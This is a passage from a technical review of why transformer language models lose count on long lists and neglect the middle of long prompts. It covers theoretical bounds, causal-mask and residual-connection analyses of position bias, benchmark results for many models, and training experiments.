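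Over-squashing is a related problem, in which a vector of fixed size has to take in information from more and more tokens. Barbero and colleagues limit how strongly the final output can respond to an input token by adding up the attention weights along every route between them. To simplify the proof, they treat the attention weights as independent of the input and normalisation as a constant. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, give a version for any two tokens. If h_s is the vector of a source token and h_d is the vector of a later token r layers further up, then

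‖∂h_d / ∂h_s‖ ≤ C^r · [(I + A₁)(I + A₂) … (I + A_r)]_ds,

where each A is the table of attention weights in one layer, I represents the residual connection and C is a constant. Every row of A adds up to 1, so every row of I + A adds up to 2, and every row of the product adds up to 2^r. The bounds for all source tokens together therefore come to (2C)^r, whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. With n tokens, the average bound is at most (2C)^r/n, which shrinks at the same rate as in Hahn's result. (Early tokens have more routes to the end, which favours them, but a count needs every token equally.) Since C may be large, the formula doesn't predict the length at which counting fails.

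*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) covers a different task, counting one kind of token among many. With m kinds of token and embeddings of d numbers, some input of length N + 1 causes an error of at least

N/2 − (H·K₁·K₂)^L · R / (m^(1/d) − 1),

where L is the number of layers, H is the number of attention heads in each, and K₁, K₂ and R limit the sizes of weights and embeddings. When many kinds of token crowd into few dimensions, some have nearly the same embedding and the network confuses them. But in large models d runs into the thousands, so m^(1/d) is barely above 1, the subtracted term is huge and the bound rules out little. It also can't explain errors on a list of identical items.

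### Counting one item at a time

People usually count by adding one for each item. A traditional recurrent network can do this too, because it reads one token at a time and updates a stored state after each. A transformer processes the whole prompt at once, in a fixed number of layers. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) concludes that N layers allow at most N sequential steps, so a network that counts one by one cannot count past about N items, or a fixed multiple of N.

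A network could avoid this limit with a faster method, adding neighbouring items in pairs in one layer, then adding those sums in pairs in the next, and so on, to count 1,024 items in ten layers. Limited depth therefore can't by itself explain why a model with dozens of layers loses count at 50 items.

Thinking removes the limit on steps because the model runs another pass for each token it writes. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that, under ideal assumptions, a model that writes down its running count can count perfectly. In practice, the model also has to find the next item, which is hard when all the items look alike.

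### How far current models can count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how far 205 models released since 2023 can count. They gave each model a list such as "a, a, a", asked how many a's it contained and accepted only the exact number. They began with one item and lengthened the list up to 3,000. A model's capacity is the length up to which it is right more often than not, which allows for the isolated errors that nearly all the models made. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, an earlier version of the paper from May 2026, called this measure Stable Counting Capacity.

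Every model whose limit could be determined lost count far below the ceiling. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with thinking on. Median capacity rose from 27 items for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026. Over the same two years, the median maximum input length rose from 128,000 tokens to a million.

| Model | Capacity, thinking off | Capacity, thinking on |
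|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |

Results from repeated tests of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small differences in the table mean little. Results also depend on the symbols used. Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 a's separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). Still, across 16 models and 11 kinds of list, differences between models accounted for about three quarters of the variation.

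Dai and Fan tested 77 models with thinking on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with thinking on. Their explanation is that a model can't link a written number to its place in the list. If it writes "37" partway through, nothing marks the 37th item, so it can't resume counting from there. Models do much better when each step has a name. Claude Sonnet 5 could follow a chain of about 300 links from word to word, more than three times its counting capacity.

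The models' written reasoning often contained no usable count. Dai and Fan read 697 examples with wrong answers, and in 434 of them the answer didn't follow from the reasoning. Some models copied the list with too many or too few items, then counted the copy. One model stopped counting at 93 but still gave the correct answer, 198.

The models weren't allowed to run code, which would have made the counting itself trivial. Even with code, though, a model may make mistakes when copying the list into its program. When asked only to copy the list into a tool call, Gemini 3.7 Flash was reliable up to 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448.

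The simple averaging example explains little of this pattern. Half the models failed at 50 items or fewer, well before the first collision at 189, while the best ones counted past 600. As an average loses precision, the last digit should become unreliable first, yet Gemini 3.7 Flash was often wrong by exactly 100. Asked for only the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 tests on lists of up to 479 items. This model thinks before answering, so it may have lost the hundred in its written work, but Gemma 4 26B answered immediately and was most often wrong by exactly ten. The theorem on representational collapse doesn't strictly apply either, because these lists alternate between items and commas instead of repeating a single token.

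Dai and Fan also trained linear probes to recover the count from six open-weight models. On lists that a model could count, probes on early layers gave the exact number 69% to 96% of the time, and those on the last layer did worse. On longer lists, the early-layer estimates still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the last-layer estimates fell. No layer they probed still contained an exact count, so part of the information was missing, and the later layers failed to use what remained. Dai and Fan report that *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found almost exact counts inside Llama and Qwen models, which a late feed-forward block then overwrote. This resembles the late suppression that Datta and colleagues found for letters.

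In the first version of their study, Dai and Fan concluded that models go through a limited set of internal states, much as people count on their fingers, and guess when the states run out, rather than applying a counting rule. This would explain why accuracy collapses suddenly, typically from above 80% to below 20% while the list grows by about a tenth of the model's capacity. It fits less well with the early-layer estimates that keep rising after the collapse.

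The revised version treats counting as a possible test of "task modeling", the ability to keep a running summary that depends on every step so far and that no single token records. In 24 models, counting capacity correlated with the length of the tasks a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, even after controlling for general capability. Dai and Fan say they haven't shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. They also weakened their claim that other tasks compete with counting for the same internal resource. In repeated tests of two models, only one of the added tasks in each lowered the count by more than the control tasks did.

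### Whether more counting data would help

Training affects where a model fails. DeepSeek's V3 and V3.1 have the same architecture and size, yet when answering without a thinking step, the March 2025 version of V3 counted to 30 and V3.1 only to 15. Dai and Fan tested only models that were already trained, so their results don't show how far a large model could count if its training data included many long lists.

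Smaller experiments suggest that examples alone may not teach a transformer to count beyond the lengths it has seen. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained several kinds of network to count and tested them on longer sequences. Traditional recurrent networks easily counted past their training range, while transformers needed positional embeddings to do so. In *What they do when in doubt* (2020), an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, learned to count perfectly from a single training example. The amount of data needed to learn counting therefore depends heavily on the architecture.

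Recurrent models can still count poorly. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that state space models, a newer recurrent design, can keep counters with no upper limit. But Chang and Bisk found that modern recurrent networks generalised counting much less well than traditional ones. Qwen3-Next, a large language model that replaces most of its softmax attention with recurrent layers, had a capacity of only 37 without thinking in Dai and Fan's tests.

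Any network with fixed memory must eventually lose count, but the limit can be very high. Twenty binary digits are enough to count past a million, and a single vector in a large model has thousands of numbers. More counting data would therefore probably move the point of failure well beyond 50 items. The model could count far beyond the longest lists in training only if it also learned a method that works at any length, which transformers seem to do only with suitable positional encoding.

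## How the causal mask and residual connections favour some positions

Language models often use the middle of a long prompt less well than its two ends, a position bias known as "lost in the middle". This bias may come partly from training text. But Chowdhury measured a similar pattern of influence in an untrained network, where it can only come from the design, and also derived the pattern mathematically. The causal mask gives early tokens extra influence, and residual connections do the same for the last token.

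### Three tokens and two layers

An untrained network has random queries and keys, so each query matches every key about equally well. Attention therefore gives nearly the same weight to every token the causal mask allows, and position i averages positions 1 to i. The calculation leaves out the feed-forward networks because they don't move information between positions.

Let a, b and c be the vectors of three tokens. After one layer without residual connections, the first position holds a, the second holds (a + b)/2 and the third holds (a + b + c)/3. So far, all three tokens influence the last position equally. In the second layer, the last position averages these three results. Token a is part of all of them, b is part of two and c is part of only one, so the last position now holds

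(1/3)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3)·a + (1/3)(1/2 + 1/3)·b + (1/3)(1/3)·c = (11/18)·a + (5/18)·b + (2/18)·c.

The first token, a, has more than five times the influence of the last, even though no attention weight favoured it. It benefits from the causal mask, which allows information from a to reach the positions of b and c but blocks information from b and c from reaching a's position.

Residual connections change this result. Dividing the sum of a position's old vector and its attention output by the total weight gives an average, in which attention has a share α, the mixing weight. With α = 1/2, each position keeps half of its own vector and takes the other half from the average over the positions it can see. After one layer, the three positions hold a, (1/4)·a + (3/4)·b and (1/6)·a + (1/6)·b + (2/3)·c. Applying the same rule again gives the last position

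(23/72)·a + (17/72)·b + (32/72)·c.

Influence is now lowest in the middle, which makes a small U-shape. The last token has the most influence because half of its vector skips the mixing in each layer.

### Longer inputs and deeper networks

For long inputs, let x be a token's place in the text, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end, and let H be the number of layers. Without residual connections, the token's influence on the last position is

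ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

on a scale where 1 is an even share. A single layer has no bias, because the formula then gives 1 everywhere. Each further layer averages over vectors that already contain more of the early tokens.

| Place in the input | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.01 | 1 | 4.61 | 16.28 |
| x = 0.1 | 1 | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| x = 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

With four layers, a token 1% of the way through the text has nearly 300 times the influence of one halfway through. With 24 layers and 2,048 tokens, the exact formula for finite inputs gives the first token about 99.99% of all influence.

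Residual connections let information skip the averaging in any layer, so a route through the network can contain from zero to H averaging steps. The route with no averaging steps leads only from the last token to itself, and its weight is (1 − α)^H. Routes with exactly one step spread their weight evenly over the input, and routes with more steps favour early tokens. Together, these routes make influence fall from the first token to the second-last and then jump at the last.

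The size of this jump depends heavily on the mixing weight α. In a 24-layer network with α = 0.1, the direct route gives the last token 8% of all influence. With α = 1/2, it gives only one part in 17 million, about as much as a token halfway through a 2,048-token text receives. A mixing weight that produces a clear U-shape in two layers can therefore give the last token almost no advantage in 24 layers.

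Chowdhury describes the middle of the input as a dead zone with influence of order 1/(H−1)!, which is about 4 × 10⁻²³ for 24 layers. That figure comes from the formula without residual connections. With residual connections, paths that contain one averaging step carry influence from the middle, and at α = 0.1 these paths alone give every token about a fifth of an even share. Near the end of the input, the formula also raises the influence of only the last token, whereas models that lose facts in the middle do well on whole passages there.

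### Measurements on untrained and pretrained networks

Chowdhury used gradients to measure how much the output at the last position of the untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B responds to a tiny change in each token's embedding. This measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory. The theory predicts a steady fall everywhere except at the last token, so the correlation mainly confirms the fall. If the last of the 2,048 tokens had come out lowest instead of highest, the correlation would have dropped by only about 0.003. However, the measured curve does show a sharp peak at the last token, and a comparison of the amounts of influence, not just their ranks, also found a close match.

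Removing RoPE barely matters at this stage (the rank correlation between the two versions was also 0.99). This is because rotating a random vector produces another random vector with the same distribution, so the attention weights stay nearly uniform. Untrained 12- and 24-layer versions of GPT-2 also had the U-shape. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding instead of rotating queries and keys, so the pattern doesn't depend on one kind of positional encoding.

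Chowdhury then compared the untrained Qwen2 with the pretrained version on 200 documents. The U-shape remained after training and became deeper, with the ratio of highest to lowest influence rising from about 100 to about 1,000. Training also widened the peak at the end from one token to the last 10% to 15% of the text and added sharp spikes elsewhere. When Chowdhury joined unrelated 300-token excerpts, the spikes appeared at the joins, so the pretrained network had learned to respond to breaks in the content.

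In this test the network only had to continue a document, and the most recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one. A good predictor should therefore give them much more influence than words a thousand tokens back, so the result doesn't show that training failed to remove a flaw. The test also can't show whether the network would neglect the middle if a question at the end were about it.

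Chowdhury also argues that the bias slows its own removal, because influence is weak in the middle and so are the gradients that would teach the network to use it. In a run of 100 training steps, the middle did become weaker relative to the last token, but the run covered only about 200,000 tokens from 50 documents. The argument also considers only predictions made at the end of the text, while training makes a prediction at every position. A token in the middle is recent for the predictions that come just after it, and all positions share the same weights. So the difficulty may be in learning to use distant information, wherever it appears in the text.

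### When attention is not uniform

Trained attention is far from uniform, but *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that without residual connections, the first token still dominates in the limit of infinite depth, as long as the network's weights stay within fixed bounds. Because attention weights are always positive, each position takes in some of the first token in every layer. The first position can attend only to itself, so it takes in nothing from other tokens. If every attention weight is at least ε, the influence of each later token j shrinks with the number of layers t at least as fast as (1 − (j−1)ε)^t.

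Restricting attention to a window of nearby tokens slows this collapse but doesn't prevent it. Positional encodings can have the opposite effect. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens. This favours recent tokens within a layer, but the number of indirect routes between two tokens grows with the distance between them, so the most influential token is further back after more layers. For a penalty of m per token of distance, it is about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back after t layers. With m = 0.8, that is about 2 tokens after 2 layers and 20 after 24.

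Wu and colleagues tested this on small attention networks that had to find a label in a list of eight labelled items. Even when the correct item was equally likely to be at any position in the training lists, the networks favoured earlier positions, and deeper networks favoured them more. ALiBi reduced this bias strongly and RoPE slightly. The bias was U-shaped only when the training data favoured both ends of the list.

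The theorem predicts a preference for the beginning alone, but in large trained models the most recent tokens also have a lot of influence. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain the difference by including residual connections with a separate mixing weight for each layer. They prove that, under mild conditions on the attention patterns, the causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens as depth grows. Stronger residual connections shift it towards recent ones, as does any positional encoding that favours recent tokens within each layer.

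To test the theory, they measured the mixing weights in ten pretrained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters by comparing the size of each attention output with that of the vector it is added to. They then predicted how influence varies with position and compared these predicted profiles with profiles computed from gradients on three collections of text. The distance between two profiles is 0 if they are identical and 1 if one puts all influence on the first token and the other puts it all on the last. The average distance was 0.62 for predictions without residual connections and 0.60 with a fixed mixing weight of 1/2, but only 0.09 with the measured weights. The measured weights also gave the best predictions in every test on inputs of 2,048 tokens.

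Chowdhury objects that weights measured in trained networks can't show what the design does alone. The objection is right, but it applies less to the five models that use ALiBi, for which the prediction used only the causal mask, the fixed distance penalties and the measured mixing weights. For the five models with RoPE, the prediction also used average attention patterns from the trained network, so it depended much more on the results of training.

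Herasimchyk and colleagues also changed the balance directly by multiplying every attention output in six trained models by 0.8 or 1.2, without changing the residual connections. The theory predicts that weaker attention moves influence from the beginning to the end and stronger attention does the reverse. All 24 measured changes went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero and most were smaller than predicted. In a BLOOM model with seven billion parameters, weakening attention by a fifth lowered the first 26 tokens' share of influence by 0.74 percentage points, compared with a predicted 1.21. This is good evidence that the balance between attention and residual connections still affects position bias after training.

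The collapse that Wu and colleagues predicted can still happen with residual connections. If every layer has the same mixing weight, however small, the first token dominates at infinite depth. It doesn't if the mixing weights shrink fast enough from layer to layer for their sum to stay finite. Real networks have a few dozen layers, so their behaviour depends more on the sizes of the weights than on either limit.

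### What RoPE contributes after training

Once a network has learned queries and keys that match, rotating them changes the attention weights. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives an example with 64 pairs and Llama 3's settings. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair completes more than 5,000 turns and the slowest about a hundredth of one.

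*LLM Biases* (2026) shows that in general RoPE need not favour either recent or early tokens. A pair of dimensions scores highest at the distance where the rotation cancels the angle between the learned query and key, and training can put that distance almost anywhere. Many accounts of position bias hold instead that RoPE makes attention fade with distance and so favours recent tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* supports this for the slowest-rotating pairs, when query and key point in nearly the same direction. The weight then falls roughly as e^(−c·d²θ²), where d is the distance, c is a constant and θ is the rotation per token, about 1/10,000 of a radian. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, d²θ² is only 0.01, so attention fades very slowly.

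RoPE also doesn't fully determine the positional information in a trained network. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) describes two ways attention comes to depend on a token's absolute position as well as on the distances between tokens. Under the causal mask, later tokens can attend to more tokens, so their softmax denominators sum over more terms. The first token can attend only to itself, which gives it an unusual vector, and residual connections carry such differences to later layers.

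The different speeds create a further problem in long inputs. The fast pairs let attention distinguish neighbouring positions, but over long distances their contributions vary almost like random noise. This variation can reverse a preference, so that a query for a country scores "France" above "chair" at one distance and below it at another. The slow pairs keep such preferences stable, but their contributions barely change when a token moves by one place. Wu, Du and Peng prove that, under certain conditions, there is a length beyond which a given preference can't be both stable and sensitive to position.

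They examined 49 long-input tasks and found that the main weakness was reversed preferences in reasoning tasks and insensitivity to position in retrieval. Rescaling the fast pairs without retraining raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though typical gains were smaller. These results count against Chowdhury's view that changing RoPE only treats a symptom. RoPE contributes to trained networks' failures on long inputs, even though it doesn't cause the bias of an untrained network.

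### From influence to retrieval

None of these measurements directly shows how well a model finds a fact. They are averages over many texts, and a token in the middle can have little influence on most predictions but still determine the answer to a question about it. Herasimchyk and colleagues repeated their comparison by setting whole embeddings to zero instead of using gradients and got similar profiles, so their result doesn't depend on the changes being tiny. But they still measured influence in ordinary text, and they leave the link to retrieval for future work.

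The positions with the most influence on a model's output are not always those where it is most accurate. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) compares ordinary language models with masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Influence, measured by gradients, was U-shaped across positions for both kinds, but the accuracy of the diffusion models fell steadily from one end of the input to the other. Diffusion models usually have no causal mask, so the result also suggests that a U-shape in gradients can arise without one.

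The amount of attention on the first token is also a poor guide to which positions a model recalls well. Trained models often give this token a very large weight regardless of its meaning, which is called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) tested small models, and the one with the weaker sink recalled facts less evenly across positions. The models also recalled facts best from the beginning of the input at their training length, but best from the end when the input was eight times longer. The design was the same at both lengths, so the causal mask and residual connections can't by themselves determine which end a trained model favours.

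The mask and residual connections don't guarantee a U-shape in influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct an example with three tokens in which the last gives 98% of its attention to the middle one, and the middle one gives 99% to itself. After a moderate amount of mixing, the first token has about 2% of the influence, the middle 84% and the last 14%. Huan and Yuan reach the same conclusion from a continuous-depth model in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026). In their analysis, the mask can favour the beginning and residual connections can preserve a preference for the end, but whether a U-shape results depends on the network's weights, its output layer and the data.

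Training can produce such patterns because attention weights grow exponentially with the scores. If 2,047 other tokens have a score of 0, a single token in the middle needs a score of only about 9.8 to receive 90% of the attention. With a million other tokens, it needs about 16. A network that has learned to recognise the right token can therefore attend to it in one step and bypass the long indirect routes that favour the beginning.

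Changing the model's design can also help. Lee and Clark suggest that tokens in the middle lie on so many indirect routes that they may lose some of their own information while passing on information from other tokens. They changed attention so that each position gives less weight to earlier tokens that closely match the token just before it, assuming that indirect routes have already delivered their information. This added no parameters and improved both language modelling and retrieval.

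Whether training removes the initial bias depends on what it rewards. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) covers eight pretrained models later trained for document search. The decoder models initially favoured the end of a text, while the encoder models, which have no causal mask, mildly favoured the beginning. After training, the models favoured the positions where relevant information had appeared in the training data, even when this reversed their initial preference.

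## Position failures in current models and the effect of training

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues asked language models questions about a set of documents. Accuracy was highest when the relevant document came near the beginning or end, and lowest when it was in the middle. Later tests on longer inputs didn't always show this U-shaped pattern. *HELMET* (2024) used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best on text near the end of the input, and often did better on the middle than on the beginning.

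Recent models can still show the U-shape. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of answers, on questions that depend on one sentence hidden in 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of other text. All three were least accurate when the sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4%. The causal mask and residual connections produce a similar pattern of influence in untrained networks, but training can change that pattern, so these scores can't establish whether the models' design or their training data caused the drop in accuracy.

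### Questions in the middle of a prompt

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested whether nine models could answer a school-level maths problem in the middle of a long prompt. They put the problem either in the middle of filler text or at the very end, in prompts of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The filler included similar problems with worked solutions, similar problems without answers, and, as a neutral control, news and encyclopedia text.

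The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model gained or lost when the problem moved from the end to the middle. When the problem was at the end, every model was right at least 82% of the time with both kinds of maths filler.

| Model | Solved filler, 8K | 32K | 64K | Unsolved filler, 8K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −86 | −84 | −94 | −54 | −90 | −88 |
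| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 | −76 | −20 | −94 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | −8 | −16 | −32 | −56 | −44 | −54 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −20 | −34 | −26 | −30 | −48 |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | 0 | +2 | +2 | −36 | −40 | −50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −14 | −14 | −22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | −2 | −2 | −4 | −32 | −16 | −18 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +4 | 0 | −6 | −54 | −42 | −36 |
| Kimi K2.6 (newer) | +2 | −2 | +2 | −20 | −38 | −34 |

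With solved problems as filler, GLM-4.7-FlashX had a gap but GLM-5.1 did not, and the newer MiMo model had a smaller gap than the older one. The DeepSeek and Kimi models had almost no gap to begin with. With unsolved problems as filler, all four newer models still lost 16 to 56 points. At 8,000 tokens, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost more than the older models from the same companies. Three of the newer models used thinking and GLM-5.1 did not, but this made no clear difference.

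Each score comes from only 50 problems, so its margin of error can reach 14 points either way. The comparison between older and newer models also doesn't isolate the effect of training. Three of the newer models use sparse attention, in which each position uses information from only some of the earlier ones, and the MiMo and GLM pairs each consist of a lighter model and a flagship.

When the models got a problem in the middle wrong, they had often answered a different one. Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% at the end. Most of the matches at the end were probably coincidences between small whole numbers. When the filler was 8,000 tokens of solved problems, every wrong answer from Qwen2.5-7B matched the answer to the last filler problem. The model may have learned that the question to answer usually comes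 last. This habit can't explain all the errors, because when the filler problems were unsolved, only 5% of its wrong answers matched the answer to the last one.

Neutral filler reduced accuracy much less. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88 points among solved problems but gained 2 in ordinary prose. Of the five older models, the only ones tested this way, three stayed within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem at the end, at every length. Qwen2.5-7B, however, lost about 30 points at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. For most of these models, a middle position lowered accuracy mainly when the surrounding text contained similar problems. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of their result may be better described as interference from other questions than as sensitivity to position.

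They also ran a control at 8,000 tokens that repeated the problem, using the filler that had hurt each model most. With one copy in the middle and another at the end, all nine models scored within 4 points of their usual accuracy with the problem at the end. Two copies in the middle helped less. Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 4%, while MiMo-v2-Flash rose from 22% to 70% and Kimi K2.5 from 40% to 92%. Both versions contain two copies, so repetition alone can't explain the full recovery. But a model with a copy at the end can ignore the one in the middle, so the control doesn't show why models fail when the problem is only in the middle. At 64,000 tokens, with solved problems as filler, adding a copy at the end restored the accuracy of MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi K2.5 but left Qwen2.5-7B 10 points short and GLM-4.7-FlashX 12 points short.

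On multiple-choice science questions, all nine models also did worse in the middle, by 6 to 40 points, though only Qwen2.5-7B's drop was statistically significant. MiMo-V2.5-Pro dropped 22 points, compared with 6 for its predecessor, so newer models don't improve on every task.

### When the middle causes no trouble

Models can retrieve facts from a prompt very well when the question identifies a fact exactly. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put invented facts about drugs in Claude Sonnet 4.5's prompt, such as how strongly a numbered compound binds to a numbered target, and asked for particular values. The model averaged 99% to 100% accuracy at every prompt size up to 7,000 facts, which took up 97.5% of its 200,000-token limit. It also made no mistakes on 1,000 facts written to be easily confused.

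Each run asked only 10 to 30 questions, but there were too few errors for accuracy to be much lower in the middle. Zahn and Chana had expected accuracy to fall and were arguing for an external memory system, so they had no motive to find this result. It doesn't hold for every model, since GPT-4o averaged 19% with 1,000 facts and answered none correctly with 3,000.

The question in this test names a compound and a target that occur together only once, so attention can find the fact by matching the words. The maths prompts contain many similar problems, which makes the right one much harder to single out. This difference may explain why the compound test shows almost no errors at 190,000 tokens while the maths test shows large losses at 8,000.

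The task can determine whether models do worst or best in the middle of a long document. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Accuracy was lowest in the middle when models answered questions about details or wrote a missing paragraph, but most models did best in the middle when they chose a missing sentence from several options.

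The models averaged only 21% on the sentence task, so this peak doesn't mean they understood the middle well. Li and colleagues suggest that sentences in the middle contain more names and concrete facts that match the surrounding text, while opening and closing sentences tend to resemble one another. The researchers also moved the instructions and answer options from the end of the document to other positions. Accuracy rose for gaps near the instructions and fell for gaps further away. Some apparent preferences for one part of a document may therefore depend on where the question is.

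### Counting back from the end of a list

*The Position Curse* tests a different skill, finding an item by its place in a short list. The models received a list of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words and had to name, for example, the third item from the start, the second from the end or the one two places after a given item. In other questions, they received an item and had to give its position. They received three solved examples first and, in the main tests, answered without a thinking step.

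Models were much worse at finding a list item by its position from the end than by its position from the start. On 20-item lists, the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model found the right item 83.9% of the time when counting from the start and 16.1% when counting from the end. The two-billion-parameter version scored 22.9% and 5.8%. Gemma, Llama and Ministral models showed the same asymmetry. The nine-billion-parameter model counted the items in such lists without error, so the difficulty wasn't in determining their length.

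Stronger models also made mistakes. When asked for the second-to-last letter in "X, V, Z, Y", Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 27% of the time. It was wrong most of the time when asked to repeat the second-to-last branch of code with only two branches. The code example is less clear, because each branch had two lines and the model may have misunderstood what counted as a branch.

The causal mask offers a simple explanation for the asymmetry. When a network processes the third item in a list, it has access to the two earlier items but not to the later ones. It can therefore store the item's position from the start along with the item, but it can compute the position from the end only once the list is complete.

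*The Position Curse* proposes a similar mechanism, in which the model numbers the items as it reads and must then subtract to count backwards. It adds that RoPE makes subtraction difficult, because RoPE rotates only queries and keys and never writes positions into the vectors that pass from layer to layer. The claim about RoPE is doubtful, because the causal mask also gives a network information about absolute position, and the item numbers assumed in the explanation would have to be in those vectors too.

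Thinking helps larger models. With up to 256 tokens of thinking, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model improved from 63% to 94%, almost entirely because it got better at counting from the end, though it still made frequent errors there. The Qwen3.5 models with two and four billion parameters improved little or got slightly worse.

### Whether training creates the U-shape

In another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue that models acquire the U-shape by adapting to what their training requires them to recall. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from random weights on tasks from human memory research, using lists of 64 random nouns.

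In the first task, free recall, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order, so every item mattered equally. In the second, running span, it had to give the last n items, with n drawn at random from 1 to 7. The model therefore needed the last item in every trial, the seventh from last in about one trial in seven, and earlier items in none. Other models were trained on both tasks together.

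After training on free recall alone, the models recalled nearly everything, including items in the middle of the list. They tended to start with the first item, even though the answers in the training data were in random order. Training on running span improved recall of the most recent items. Only training on both tasks produced a U-shaped accuracy curve, and only in the GPT-2 models. After the combined training, Llama still recalled nearly everything, but it now tended to start from either end of the list.

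Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern in a task closer to ordinary next-token prediction, in which the model received part of a list again and had to continue it. When the parts came evenly from the whole list, or mostly from near its end, the models became almost perfect at what they were trained on. When training combined the two, the GPT-2 models developed a clear U-shape and Llama developed a much weaker one.

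The researchers also trained a recurrent network and T5 on free recall to see what depended on architecture. T5 is a transformer that reads its input without a causal mask and writes its answer from left to right. The recurrent network recalled the beginning best and usually started there. T5 recalled all positions about equally well and was equally likely to start with any item. Because the data were the same, the preference for the beginning depended on the architecture.

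The recurrent network has no attention mask but shares the preference, so the cause may be reading from left to right in general. But these networks also differ in other ways. Salvatore and colleagues also didn't train T5 on the combined task, so the experiment doesn't show whether T5 would have avoided the U-shape.

Switching off attention layers that had a strong attention sink on the first token made free recall worse, especially for the first item, but hardly changed running span. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models' recall fell across the list, so it no longer followed a U-shape. Disabling whole layers removes more than the sink, but disrupting attention to other positions caused only local losses, which suggests that the first token had a special role.

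*Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion model that has no causal mask and was trained on inputs of up to 2,000 tokens. Dream-7B found the relevant document at every position in inputs of up to 4,000 tokens. From 8,000 tokens on, it increasingly favoured documents close to its answer, but not those at the beginning. Removing the mask may therefore remove the preference for the beginning, but a model can still develop a position bias on inputs much longer than those it was trained on.

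The memory experiments show that training can produce a deficit in the middle, but also that a causal transformer can be trained without developing one. They don't show how much of the deficit in large models comes from training, because Salvatore and colleagues didn't measure how often ordinary text requires each kind of recall. The experiments also used lists of 64 words, which are far shorter than the prompts in which current models fail.

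### What more training and changes to RoPE can fix

If a lack of suitable examples causes the deficit, adding them should reduce it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested this on Mistral-7B. The training questions depended on short passages of about 128 tokens within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the model had to learn that any position could matter. The resulting FILM-7B lost much less information in the middle. Only the training data changed, so the original architecture was capable of doing better.

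In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It has 80 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. They trained it on another 200 billion tokens to extend its input limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Three quarters of this data came from documents longer than 32,000 tokens, mainly web pages, books, scientific papers and code.

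At several stages of training, researchers hid a sentence in a long text and measured the model's perplexity on the correct answer to a question about it. Perplexity is 1 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls. At first, for inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, perplexity was especially high when the sentence was between 30% and 80% of the way through the text. Further training substantially reduced perplexity in this range.

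The usual score, which records only whether the model finds the sentence, was nearly perfect after 20 billion tokens, but perplexity kept improving until about 150 billion. A model can therefore pass a simple retrieval test while it is still learning to use long inputs.

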